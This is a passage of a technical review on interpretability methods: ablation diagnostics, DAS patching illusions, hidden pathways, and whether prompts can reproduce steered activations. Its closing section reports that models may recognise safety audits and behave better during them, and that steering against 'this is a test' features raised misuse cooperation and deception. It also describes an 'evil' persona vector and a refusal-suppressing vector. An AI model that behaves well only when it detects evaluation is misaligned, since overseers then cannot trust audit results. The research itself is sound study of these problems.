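1. Check that the feature was active. Ablating a feature that is already at zero cannot change anything, so the test needs prompts on which the measured activation is high, and a description alone can't guarantee that. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, demonstrated the problem in a small artificial network with known concepts. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 concepts had a feature whose decoder vector matched the concept's direction almost perfectly or at least closely, yet two of these features never fired when the concept was present. The network had stored pairs of concepts in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one feature for each pair, which could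 fire only for the positive side. Ablation had no effect on the other concept, but steering with a negative sign raised it strongly. Recording the plain projection onto the decoder vector, which can be negative, would reveal such a case.

2. Measure the whole output. Ablate the feature on prompts that excite it, and compute the KL divergence between the original and the altered next-token probabilities. Do this at every later position as well, because a feature that acts as a key may affect only words that come much later. For comparison, ablate other features that are active at the same positions with similar strength. If the target feature changes the output more than these controls, but the original measure didn't move, then the measure was wrong. The next thing to find out is which tokens, positions or kinds of prompt changed, as Zhou and colleagues did when they broke accuracy down by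 class.

3. If the output hardly changes, test for redundancy. The two checks that Gong and colleagues used for self-repair apply here too: remove the feature together with likely substitutes, or hold the suspected backup components at their original values during the ablation. Holding every later component fixed would be a mistake, since that also blocks any effect through attention and leaves only the direct path to the logits.

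4. If the output does change, compare the change with the exciting inputs. Look at the tokens and topics that change on many separate prompts, not just on average. If they are consistent but differ from what excites the feature, it reads one thing and writes another. If they vary with the content of the prompt, define the outcome by its role in the prompt and measure again.

| Diagnosis | Whole output after ablation, compared with controls | Result that settles it |
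|---|---|---|
| Inert on these prompts | No larger change | Still no larger change when likely substitutes are removed or held fixed |
| Redundant | No larger change | A clear change once substitutes are removed or held fixed |
| Wrong output measure | Larger change | The change falls on tokens, positions or prompts that the first measure left out |
| Reads one thing and writes another | Larger change | The same tokens or topics change across prompts, but they differ from those that excite the feature |

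The last two rows can both apply to the same feature. Arad and colleagues' "primary" feature fires on "primary" and promotes "school", so a measure that counts only "primary" misses that effect.

Inertness is the hardest of these diagnoses to establish because it depends on trying the right prompts and substitutes. A feature for youth hostels would look inert if tested only on pictures of waterfalls, no matter how many. The most useful prompts are therefore those that excite the feature and leave the model's answer uncertain, since even a small contribution from the feature can then change the answer.

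## Interventions that work by routes ordinary inputs do not use

A direction can respond strongly to inputs and change the output when patched, yet play no part in how the network ordinarily computes its output. In such cases, the intervention changes the output through a pathway that ordinary inputs do not activate. The clearest example is a network small enough to check by hand.

### A patch that passes every test

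Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a network with one input, three hidden units and one output:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 2 × h2 + h3

The input is either 1 or −1, and the output always equals it. The input reaches the output through h3. The unit h1 also copies the input, but the output does not depend on h1, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The unit h2 has a large weight in the output but is 0 on every input, which makes it a dormant direction.

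Suppose a researcher proposes (h1 + h2)/√2 as the feature that carries the input. Its activation is x/√2, which is 0.71 when x is 1 and −0.71 when x is −1, so x = 1 excites the feature. Interventions on this direction appear to support the proposal just as well.

| Run | Hidden state (h1, h2, h3) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x = −1, undisturbed | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| x = −1, direction patched from x = 1 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
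| x = 1, undisturbed | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| x = 1, direction set to its mean of 0 | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |
| x = 1, direction held at its value on x = −1 | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

By the measures of mediation analysis, the direction accounts for the whole effect of changing x from −1 to 1. The total effect is 2, patching the direction gives an indirect effect of 2, and holding the direction fixed leaves a direct effect of 0.

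The patch affects the output through h2, a unit that normally does not change. The two inputs differ by 1.41 along the direction, entirely because of h1, which the output ignores. But the patch adds this difference along the whole direction, which raises both h1 and h2 by 1, and the output multiplies the change in h2 by 2.

Patching the units themselves shows this. Copying h1 alone doesn't change the output because its weight is 0, and neither does copying h2 alone, because h2 is 0 on both inputs. Copying both units in full gives the state (1, 0, −1), and the output stays at −1.

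The input did activate the direction, but only through the half that doesn't affect the output. A search for inputs that activate a direction is therefore evidence of mediation only when it targets the part of it that can change the output. Here that part is h2, which no input activates.

Inside a transformer's MLP layer, this split has an exact form. The layer multiplies its hidden activations by an output matrix, W_out, and adds the result to the residual stream. Any direction v in the hidden activations is the sum of a part in the null space of W_out, which the multiplication turns into zero, and a perpendicular part that W_out does read:

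v = ignored part + read part

Input optimization on such a direction, v, should target the projection onto its read part. If prompts strongly activate v but barely change that projection, v has the same defect as the direction in the toy network.

### DAS and the position of a name

Nobody would choose (h1 + h2)/√2 by accident, but a search that looks only at the effect on the output might well arrive at it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, is such a search. It begins with a variable that the model might compute and with pairs of prompts, a base and a source. For each pair, the researcher works out how the model should answer the base prompt if that variable had its value from the source prompt. Then the training runs as follows:

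1. Rotate the model's state with an orthogonal matrix and set aside a few of the new coordinates as the candidate subspace.
2. Run the base prompt with those coordinates copied from the source prompt, and rotate the state back.
3. Compare the output with the desired answer, and use the gradient to adjust the rotation. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. After training, measure on new pairs how often the patched model gives the desired answer. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

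The objective scores only the patched output. It has no term for whether ordinary inputs affect the output through the subspace, so in the toy network, h3 and (h1 + h2)/√2 would score the same.

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a case in GPT-2 small, using the name-identification task from the earlier discussion of self-repair. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to the store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model has to predict the recipient's name. The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the last token whether the repeated name came first or second. The name movers in later layers use this information to attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

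The experiment patched activations between prompts that differ only in the order of the two names at the start. Both prompts have the same right answer, so replacing the whole prompt would change little. But copying only the position signal should make the name movers attend to the wrong position, and the model should then shift towards the wrong name, "John". The logit difference between the right and wrong names averages about 3.5, and a patch's score is the share of this difference it removes.

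DAS searched the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP at the last token. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP, which sits between the heads that write the position and the heads that read it.

| Copied from the other prompt | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
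| Only the part of it that W_out reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part of it that W_out ignores | 0% | 0% |

Copying the activation along one direction found by DAS removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, on names and sentence templates outside DAS's training data. Copying the entire layer, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the preference.

The details closely match the toy network. The ignored and read parts of the direction have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75. Makelov and colleagues prove that we should expect a near-equal mixture, because the effect of mixing a disconnected and a dormant direction at an angle α is proportional to cos α × sin α, which peaks at 45 degrees. The two orders of names separate clearly along the ignored part and much less along the read part. The read part isn't completely dormant, as the 13.5% for that part alone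 indicates, but most of the effect disappears without the ignored part. Larger subspaces have the same problem. A 100-dimensional subspace removed 62% of the logit difference, but only 17% once the experimenters separated its ignored and read parts.

The most informative control used an MLP with random weights that produced outputs of the same size as the real layer's. The experimenters trained DAS on its hidden activations and added the effect of the patch to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction did. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so the patch's success depends mainly on the layer's position in the model.

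Makelov and colleagues argue that most MLP layers in such a position will contain a direction like this. W_out can write in every direction of the residual stream, so some hidden direction will produce whatever signal the later heads read. The hidden activations also differ between prompts because the residual stream does, and some of those differences lie in the space that W_out maps to zero. In GPT-2 small, that space has at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions. DAS only has to add a direction in this space that distinguishes the prompts to the direction that produces the signal.

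"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports that patching a single direction in an MLP activation could make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although copying the whole activation had a negligible effect. The paper also shows that every patch of this kind corresponds to a small permanent edit of the MLP's output weights, W_out, with the same effect at that token. This helps explain the earlier finding that editing a fact often works in layers where the model doesn't seem to store it. Such an edit may be enough for someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but its success doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

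### Whether to call it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue mainly that splitting a direction into ignored and read parts also rules out good directions.

Their example is h3, the unit that actually carries the input in the toy network. The output reads the state along (0, 2, 1), so h3, written (0, 0, 1), splits into a read part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and an ignored part (0, −0.4, 0.8). When x is 1, patching h3 with its value from x = 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching only the read part produces 20% of that change, for an output of 1.8, so h3 would also be an illusion by this test.

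That 20% depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues leave the read part at its reduced length, whereas patching along the line it spans, as Makelov and colleagues describe the test, amounts to stretching it back to length 1. With this scaling h3 keeps its full effect, but so does (h1 + h2)/√2. The toy network has only one output, so the read part of any direction lies along (0, 2, 1), and patching along that line always reproduces the whole change. A search for exciting inputs has the same problem, because every input moves the state along (0, 2, 1) through h3. In the toy network one has to drop h1 by hand, or copy h1 and h2 whole. The split is more informative in GPT-2, where W_out reads 768 dimensions instead of one.

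Wu and colleagues also point out that activations naturally vary in ways that do not affect later layers. A direction that describes this variation well will usually overlap with the null space, so a large null-space part is not a flaw in itself, but it is a reason to run further tests. The direction in GPT-2 is doubtful because its effect mostly vanishes when that part is removed.

Their deeper objection concerns coordinates. One can describe the same toy network with (h1 + h2)/√2 and (h2 − h1)/√2 in place of h1 and h2. The three contributions to the output are then

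output = x − x + x

On this reading, (h1 + h2)/√2 is a real copy of the input. A second copy with the opposite sign normally cancels it, and patching only one of them prevents the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the point and give another set of coordinates in which the roles swap, so that (h1 + h2)/√2 carries the input and h3 is a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. We cannot tell from the algebra alone which description is true.

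GPT-2's MLP might likewise contain two position signals whose effects cancel, which would explain why copying the whole layer does so little. Cancellation does occur in language models, and the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues measured are an example. Makelov and colleagues nonetheless think it unlikely here, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in practically every MLP between two communicating heads. They add that in a real model, unlike in the toy model, no change of coordinates within the layer makes the direction look natural. That would require mixing the MLP's activations with the residual stream that bypasses it, and these are separate parts of the computation.

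The random-weights control matters most here because a layer with random weights also has two cancelling parts. Finding them in GPT-2 is therefore not evidence that training put them there.

Wu and colleagues also object to measuring the effect by logit difference, because a patch can halve the logit difference without changing any answers. This patch flipped only 4.2% of them. When they repeated the search, they also got about 4%, which they took as a failure to find any relevant structure. But a logit difference of 3.5 makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and removing 46.7% of that difference lowers the ratio to between 6 and 7. That is a large effect for one direction in one layer, since several heads contribute to writing the position.

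Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. That experiment trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so DAS only had to find a direction that produces one fixed answer.

Neither group concludes that the layer 8 MLP supplies the position, so they agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. On ordinary prompts, two signals that always cancel have the same effect as no signal. The cancelling parts could affect the model's behaviour only if an input changed one without the other. Makelov and colleagues still recommend running DAS on the residual stream, where it found a position direction that held up under further checks.

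### Harmless and harmful departures from natural states

No input to the toy network produces the patched state (0, 1, −1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, argue that interventions commonly produce states that diverge from the natural ones. Suppose the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that patching coordinates in every possible combination will produce some states outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also measured divergence in language models for three common methods: adding a difference of means, replacing a state with its SAE reconstruction, and DAS.

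A departure from ordinary activations is harmless if it does not affect later computation, as when it lies in the null space of the next matrix. It can also be harmless when the patch changes only the size of some quantity and later layers use only its sign.

The harmful cases involve a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that is silent on natural inputs and becomes active under the intervention. Grant and colleagues give an example with four inputs and three hidden units, in which a positive sum of the hidden units means class A. The third unit computes

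ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

| Natural state | Class | Third unit | Sum of all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | A | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | A | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | B | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either B state makes the network answer A, so the intervention appears to succeed in both cases. For (0, 0, 1, 1), the answer comes from the first unit, which also produces that answer for some natural A states. For (0, 0, 1, 0), it comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural state activates. We can't tell from the output alone which route the network used.

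Moving the second patched state back to the nearest mixture of natural A states removes the effect, and Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the departure caused the effect. The confirmation is weaker than it sounds, because a state between natural states need not be natural itself. The mixture here is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two A states, and the network doesn't classify it as A either.

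A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extension of the example, a signal from elsewhere in the network can push the answer to a third class, C. The patched state switches to C once this signal exceeds 0.75, but natural states would not switch at that level. Someone who tested the patch only in contexts with a weaker signal would see nothing wrong.

If an intervention works through a pathway that ordinary inputs don't use, that is a problem for only some claims. The intervention can still show that adding a vector makes the model refuse, but the unusual pathway undermines the claim that the model ordinarily refuses because of that direction.

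As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training objective that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. They caution that this reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

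### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In a real model, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway or can check a method for detecting them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

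A planted unit computes

activation = ReLU(projection of the state onto a chosen direction − threshold)

In each configuration, Liu and Chen planted 24 units in the model and ran about 1,500 interventions. Each unit's threshold lies just above the highest projection on any benchmark prompt, so the unit stays off on all of those prompts and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes the state further can switch the unit on. Liu and Chen then switched the planted units off and checked which successful interventions no longer worked, because those had succeeded by the wrong mechanism, through the planted units.

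The planted units took four forms. Some wrote directly to the output, some fed into one existing neuron, and some fed into 64 existing neurons. The hardest to detect fed into 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so that only the combination of values was unusual.

The obvious detector measures how far the patched state lies from the nearest natural state. Liu and Chen propose a test further downstream. They rerun the patched model while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears:

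score = log odds lost by holding neurons in range / typical log odds on natural prompts

The table gives the range of scores across models and tasks for picking out wrong-mechanism successes from all successes. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Planted pathway pushes neurons out of range | Every neuron stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the patched state to the nearest natural state | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
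| Distance of later MLP activity from natural activity | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.35 to 0.91 |
| Log odds lost by holding neurons in range | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| The same, after first projecting activity onto nearby natural patterns | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

Distance from natural states, measured at the site of the patch, was useless and often misleading for identifying interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. Those interventions tended to lie closer to natural states than ones that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. A plausible reason is that a small change is enough to alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

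Keeping neurons within their normal range works well for pathways that push them outside it, but the test's design partly guarantees those scores. The new units are always zero on ordinary inputs, so keeping them in range is nearly the same operation that defined the correct answers. The last column is a fairer test, and no detector was reliable on it.

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways of the three easier forms, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on those pathways. They also trained a version of DAS that could use neither the 32 directions in which the state varies most nor the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. This version still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and at least three quarters of those successes depended mainly on planted pathways. So success in a subspace that excludes the likely mechanism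 is poor evidence of a second mechanism.

In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural downstream activity on the same task cut the share of ordinary DAS successes that depended on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. For the restricted DAS, the penalty reduced the number of false successes, but almost all of the remaining ones still used the planted pathways.

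These pathways were designed to be easy to exploit, so the results are little evidence of how often real models contain them. To measure this, Liu and Chen applied the range test to unmodified models and counted successful interventions that lost more than a typical natural margin. For ordinary patching, difference-of-means patching and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes did so in every model and task. Even restricted DAS had no such cases among 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B when it excluded only one leading component.

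The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. With one leading component excluded, 49 of 154 restricted DAS successes on the "is" or "are" task crossed the threshold, as did 10 of 71 on the "he" or "she" task. All of them came from patches at the last token in layer 20 and involved ordinarily active neurons that the patch had pushed outside their usual range. Without planted pathways to check against, these successes can only be suspected of using routes that ordinary inputs do not.

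The low rate elsewhere is evidence only against pathways that push neurons outside their normal range. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left that range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. The test would also miss a pathway through attention, because it covers only MLP neurons at the last token. The low rate does not contradict Makelov and colleagues, whose direction lay in the hidden activations of an MLP. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer such cases.

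### When a part does more than the whole

Published studies often report a learned direction that changes the output more than copying the entire state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give an explanation that needs no interference and is simpler than the idea that the direction isolates the variable from interfering signals.

Let Δ be the change in the state between two prompts, and w the gradient of the log odds with respect to the state. For a direction d of length 1, patching has approximately this effect:

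effect of d ≈ (w · d) × (d · Δ)

One factor measures how strongly the output depends on the direction, and the other measures how far changing the input moves the state along it. Patching the whole state changes the output by w · Δ. If we split the state into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each one add up to this total. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions together move the output the opposite way.

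The toy network is linear, so the formula is exact. With w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (2, 0, 2), whole-state patching changes the output by 2. The directions (h1 + h2)/√2, (h2 − h1)/√2 and h3 contribute 2, −2 and 2. The direction with the largest effect is roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), halfway between w and Δ. Patching it changes the output by 4.16, from −1 to 3.16, a value the network never produces for inputs of 1 and −1. Its effect is larger than h3's because it combines the direction in which the inputs move the hidden state (Δ) with the direction that affects the output (w), not because it represents the input better.

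Where all pairs of prompts share one readout direction, the angle θ between that direction and the average change in the state predicts the largest possible effect:

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

In the toy network, θ is about 72 degrees and the ratio is 2.08. In the language models that Tanyel and Ayvaz examined, on tasks with two fixed answers, the median angle just before the output was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3.

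A method's training objective determines whether it reaches this maximum. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more likely, so training always favours a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 models and 90 tasks. At the last state before the output, whole-state patching gives exactly the total effect of replacing the prompt. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to squared error from the total effect, DAS's effect differed from the total effect by a median of 3%.

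Earlier in the network, most sites carry only part of the total effect, so one has to measure the whole-state effect at each site. In six small models, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output in the intended direction although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when the experimenters patched the site together with whichever other part of the sentence helped most. Most of the DAS effects at these 4,300 sites were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

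For example, Tanyel and Ayvaz had Qwen2.5-0.5B finish a conclusion about a film in a review, one version of which contained "I cherished it". Copying the whole layer 10 state at the verb moved the answer by 9% of the total effect, while copying only one learned direction there moved it by 86%. When they held all later attention patterns at their original values, the learned direction's effect also dropped to 9%.

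Attention is a likely place for such routes because of the softmax. A token that receives 1% of the attention has little influence, but raising its attention score by about 4.6 increases its share to roughly half. Whole-state patching raises the score only if the inputs differ in something the attention head reads. A learned direction can raise it even when they don't, by combining something that differs between the inputs with something the head reads, as in the toy network. Across all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the summed excess of DAS over whole-state patching, but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching.

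The same comparison changes how some published rankings should be read. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating features, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the maps in six models and found that this lead was almost entirely excess and did not come from DAS picking better locations. Ranking methods by effect size therefore favours those optimised to produce the largest effect.

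They recommend a check for any learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with an interval, and also try the site together with one other part of the prompt.
2. Divide the learned direction's effect by this reference. Attribute anything above 1 to the training objective, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

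In each case they also hold attention fixed to measure how much of the effect depends on it. For the layer 8 MLP in GPT-2, this comparison gives 46.7% versus −8%, so the third step applies.

Whole-state patching is a good reference because it involves no training and copies only what the network computed. But it measures a net effect, so it cannot distinguish an inactive site from one where two real signals cancel, and it does not settle the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. A direction whose effect does not exceed this reference may still work by a route ordinary inputs do not use. In the toy network, patching along (h1 + h2)/√2 has exactly the same effect as copying all three units, so a comparison with the full state would find no excess. The excess appears only in a comparison with copying h1 and h2 by themselves, so the reference has to come from the component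 under study.

Tanyel and Ayvaz worry that an edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour might suppress it through a route that the network doesn't use for that behaviour, leaving the network's own route intact. They have not tested this. They also leave open whether some unusual input could activate the routes that learned directions use. No input can do this in the toy network, because h2 is 0 for every input. In a language model, the direct test is to optimize prompts to activate the part of the learned direction that later layers read.

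## Whether a prompt can produce the state that steering creates

If steering works through the same mechanism as ordinary inputs, some prompt should put the network in a similar state. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the steered state. They conclude that steering a model into some behaviour is not evidence that a user could prompt it into that behaviour. That is good advice, but the theorem supports it less than it seems to, because almost any change to a state, even one that has no effect, makes that exact state unreachable by a prompt.

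### The theorem

A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could number all possible prompts. Each prompt produces one state at each token position, so one could number the reachable states too. Activation space is continuous, and a numbered list of points takes up no volume in it. A random steering vector therefore has zero probability of producing a reachable state, just as adding a random number between 0 and 1 to 3 has zero probability of producing a whole number.

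Real steering vectors are usually differences between average states on two sets of prompts, not random vectors. Because they come from the same network as the states, counting alone doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the steered state. For example, if each set contains a single prompt, x and x′, the vector is state(x′) − state(x), and adding it to the state on x gives the state on x′. The theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each set. It also requires that the prompts differ in length and that no position holds the same token throughout a set. Chat models violate this last condition as written because they wrap every prompt in the same opening and closing tokens. This probably doesn't matter, since what the two sets share tends to cancel in the subtraction.

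The proof treats the distance between the two states as a function of the network's weights:

g(weights) = |state on another prompt − (state on the original prompt + steering vector)|²

1. If the MLPs use a smooth function such as GELU, g is real-analytic, which means that it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1.
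2. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find one setting of the weights for which the distance is positive. Mishra and colleagues construct one for each case. In the simplest, they switch off every layer, so that the state only encodes the token's position.
3. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) had already shown, for a similar function, that a finite number of training steps doesn't change this.
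4. This holds for any particular pair of prompts. Because one can number the prompts, the probabilities for all pairs still add up to zero.

Someone could choose a steering vector that makes the steered state match a prompted state at one token. Mishra and colleagues prove that if the same vector is also added at the next token, the steered and prompted states there almost surely differ.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real models round their numbers. A state of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers has at most 2^32,768 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of about 2,000 tokens than there are values, so some prompts must share a state at any given position. The counting argument therefore no longer rules out a prompt that produces a particular steered state, though it doesn't show that one exists. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this difference,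 and they found the same experimental pattern in a model rounded to four bits.

### Turning states back into prompts

The experiments used three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. One steering vector represented an "evil" persona. The Llama model was given a prompt about how to advise someone who wants to get ahead quickly in their career. Without steering, its output recommended clear goals, strong skills and a network. With the vector added, its output recommended not wasting time on mediocre people and not hesitating to sabotage others.

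Mishra and colleagues searched for a prompt that would produce a given state, using an inversion algorithm from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. The algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary in the first position, keeps the one whose state matches the recorded state, and repeats this for each later position. It recovered the original prompt from natural states in all three models. On steered states, it found no match even for the first token, for any model or prompt.

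This failure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a language model processes text from left to right and the state at the first token depends on that token alone. At that position, the search compared the steered state with only one natural state per vocabulary entry. Many models also begin every prompt with the same marker token, so no wording can change the state at the first position.

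Mishra and colleagues then took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match. This mostly recovered the original question, which the model answered with ordinary career advice. They infer that steering shifts states in a way no other prompt can reproduce. A simpler explanation is that distances between whole states depend heavily on the words in the prompt, so the nearest prompt is the one with the same words. A prompt asking the model to play a ruthless adviser could push it as far towards the persona as steering does and still produce a state that counts as distant.

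The algorithm also assumes that the hidden prompt is as long as the original. To test longer prompts, the researchers used a second vector, which suppresses refusal, and placed examples of the steered behaviour before the test question. With enough examples, the Llama model often behaved as it did under steering. But its state at the words of the question and answer moved further from the steered state, and the prompt with no examples gave the closest match. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly.

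Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the vector work by different mechanisms. They may be right, but a growing distance from the steered state is weak evidence for this. When the text is identical and the vector is added at one layer, that distance is the length of the vector. Adding any text in front changes the state for many reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Repeating the measurement with equally long but irrelevant examples would show how much of the growth comes from these unrelated changes.

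In another test, the Llama model copied a steered reply word for word from its prompt, and again its internal states did not match the steered ones. This agrees with the theorem, but it also shows that two different states can produce the same text. The theorem therefore can't rule out a prompt that produces the steered behaviour, although Mishra and colleagues sometimes describe it as if it does.

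### Close enough for what?

The theorem gives no information about how far a steered state is from the nearest reachable one. It applies even to a random vector a billionth as long as a typical state, and adding that vector would make the state unreachable without changing a word of the output. A set whose members can be numbered also need not leave large gaps. The fractions can be numbered, yet there is a fraction as close as you like to any point on the number line.

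Suppose a state has two entries, the natural state is (1, 0), and steering adds 3 to the first entry, which gives (4, 0). Another prompt produces (4, 6). This state is 6 away from the steered state, twice as far as the natural state is, so an inversion algorithm would reject the prompt. But it has the same value as the steered state along the steering direction. It also has the same effect on the output if later layers use only the first entry, but it may not if they also use the second.

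For a causal claim, it matters whether inputs can move the activation as far along the direction as steering does, whether they bring the whole activation close to the steered state, and whether the output depends on any remaining difference. Researchers have studied each of these questions to some extent, but rarely all three for the same vector.

For many SAE features, optimized prompts exceed the highest activation found in a corpus, so some text can produce the same value along the feature's direction as steering up to that level. Steering vectors can go much further, as Shih and colleagues' function vectors did. It is still unknown whether a prompt can match the value that steering produces along the persona vector, because Mishra and colleagues compared whole states, not their projections onto that vector.

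Mishra and colleagues leave to future work the question of how closely a prompt can match the whole steered state. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) studies the reverse, training steering methods to imitate the effect of a prompt. On persona data, it measured the relative error between prompted and steered activations in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some methods that steer at every layer came close to the prompted activations in some layers, but their vectors had little similarity to one another. So steering can approximate at least some prompted states, but even a close match doesn't identify one vector as the right one. These results don't show whether prompts can approximate the states that an ordinary steering vector creates, particularly one with a large norm.

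*Dependence on the remaining difference.* Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give conditions under which the difference has no effect on one attention head. The head's output is an average of the values at earlier tokens, weighted by attention. Suppose the last token of a prompt has weight 1 and value 2, all earlier tokens together have weight 4 and value 1, and someone appends a token with weight 3 and value 6. The output becomes

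(4 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 8 = 3

Steering can produce the same output without the extra token. It has to give the last token the combined weight of 4 and the average value of 5:

(4 × 1 + 4 × 5) / 8 = 3

The state at the last token differs from its state under either prompt, but the head's output is the same as with the longer prompt. A vector with this effect exists whenever a change to the state can alter how much attention a token receives without altering that token's value.

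The match holds for a particular reading position and weakens elsewhere. Zhu and Zhu prove that the error at a new reading position is at most proportional to a measure of how far its state is from those for which the match is exact. In the open model OLMo 3 7B, the errors grew with this distance and tended to be larger with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens. The proof covers single layers and holds the surrounding states fixed, so it doesn't show that a whole model would respond to steering as it does to a prompt.

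Zhu and Zhu's behavioural results suggest that the steered state may matter only briefly. Across four models and five tasks, including politeness and sentiment, steering only the last token of the prompt often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the reply. The effect could persist through the altered state, which later tokens can still attend to, or through the words already generated. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. If the effect persists through the words, a prompt containing the same polite opening should have much the same effect, even if the steered state that first produced that opening is very different from the state the prompt creates.

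Evidence also suggests that a network can use the difference between steered and natural states. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when their activations contained an added vector. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts outside its training set, named the concept in 71.2% of cases, and raised no false alarms on unsteered inputs. We therefore can't assume that the rest of the network ignores whatever separates a steered state from a prompted one, although later layers may do so without this training.

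### Steering against "this is a test"

Safety audits now depend on these distinctions. A model that recognises an audit may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Developers therefore look for directions that represent "this is a test", steer against them, and run the audit again. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes doing this with staged temptations and long conversations. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the features came from a set that had grown stronger during alignment training. Mishra and colleagues cite the result as a rise in unsafe responses from almost none to 8% in one trial with one vector.

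Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Some misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and effects elsewhere were limited, according to the system card as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic later ran similar tests on Claude Mythos Preview in April and on Claude Opus 4.7, where deception rose more than in earlier models.

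In the notation of mediation analysis, such an audit measures

Y(x, low value) − Y(x, f(x))

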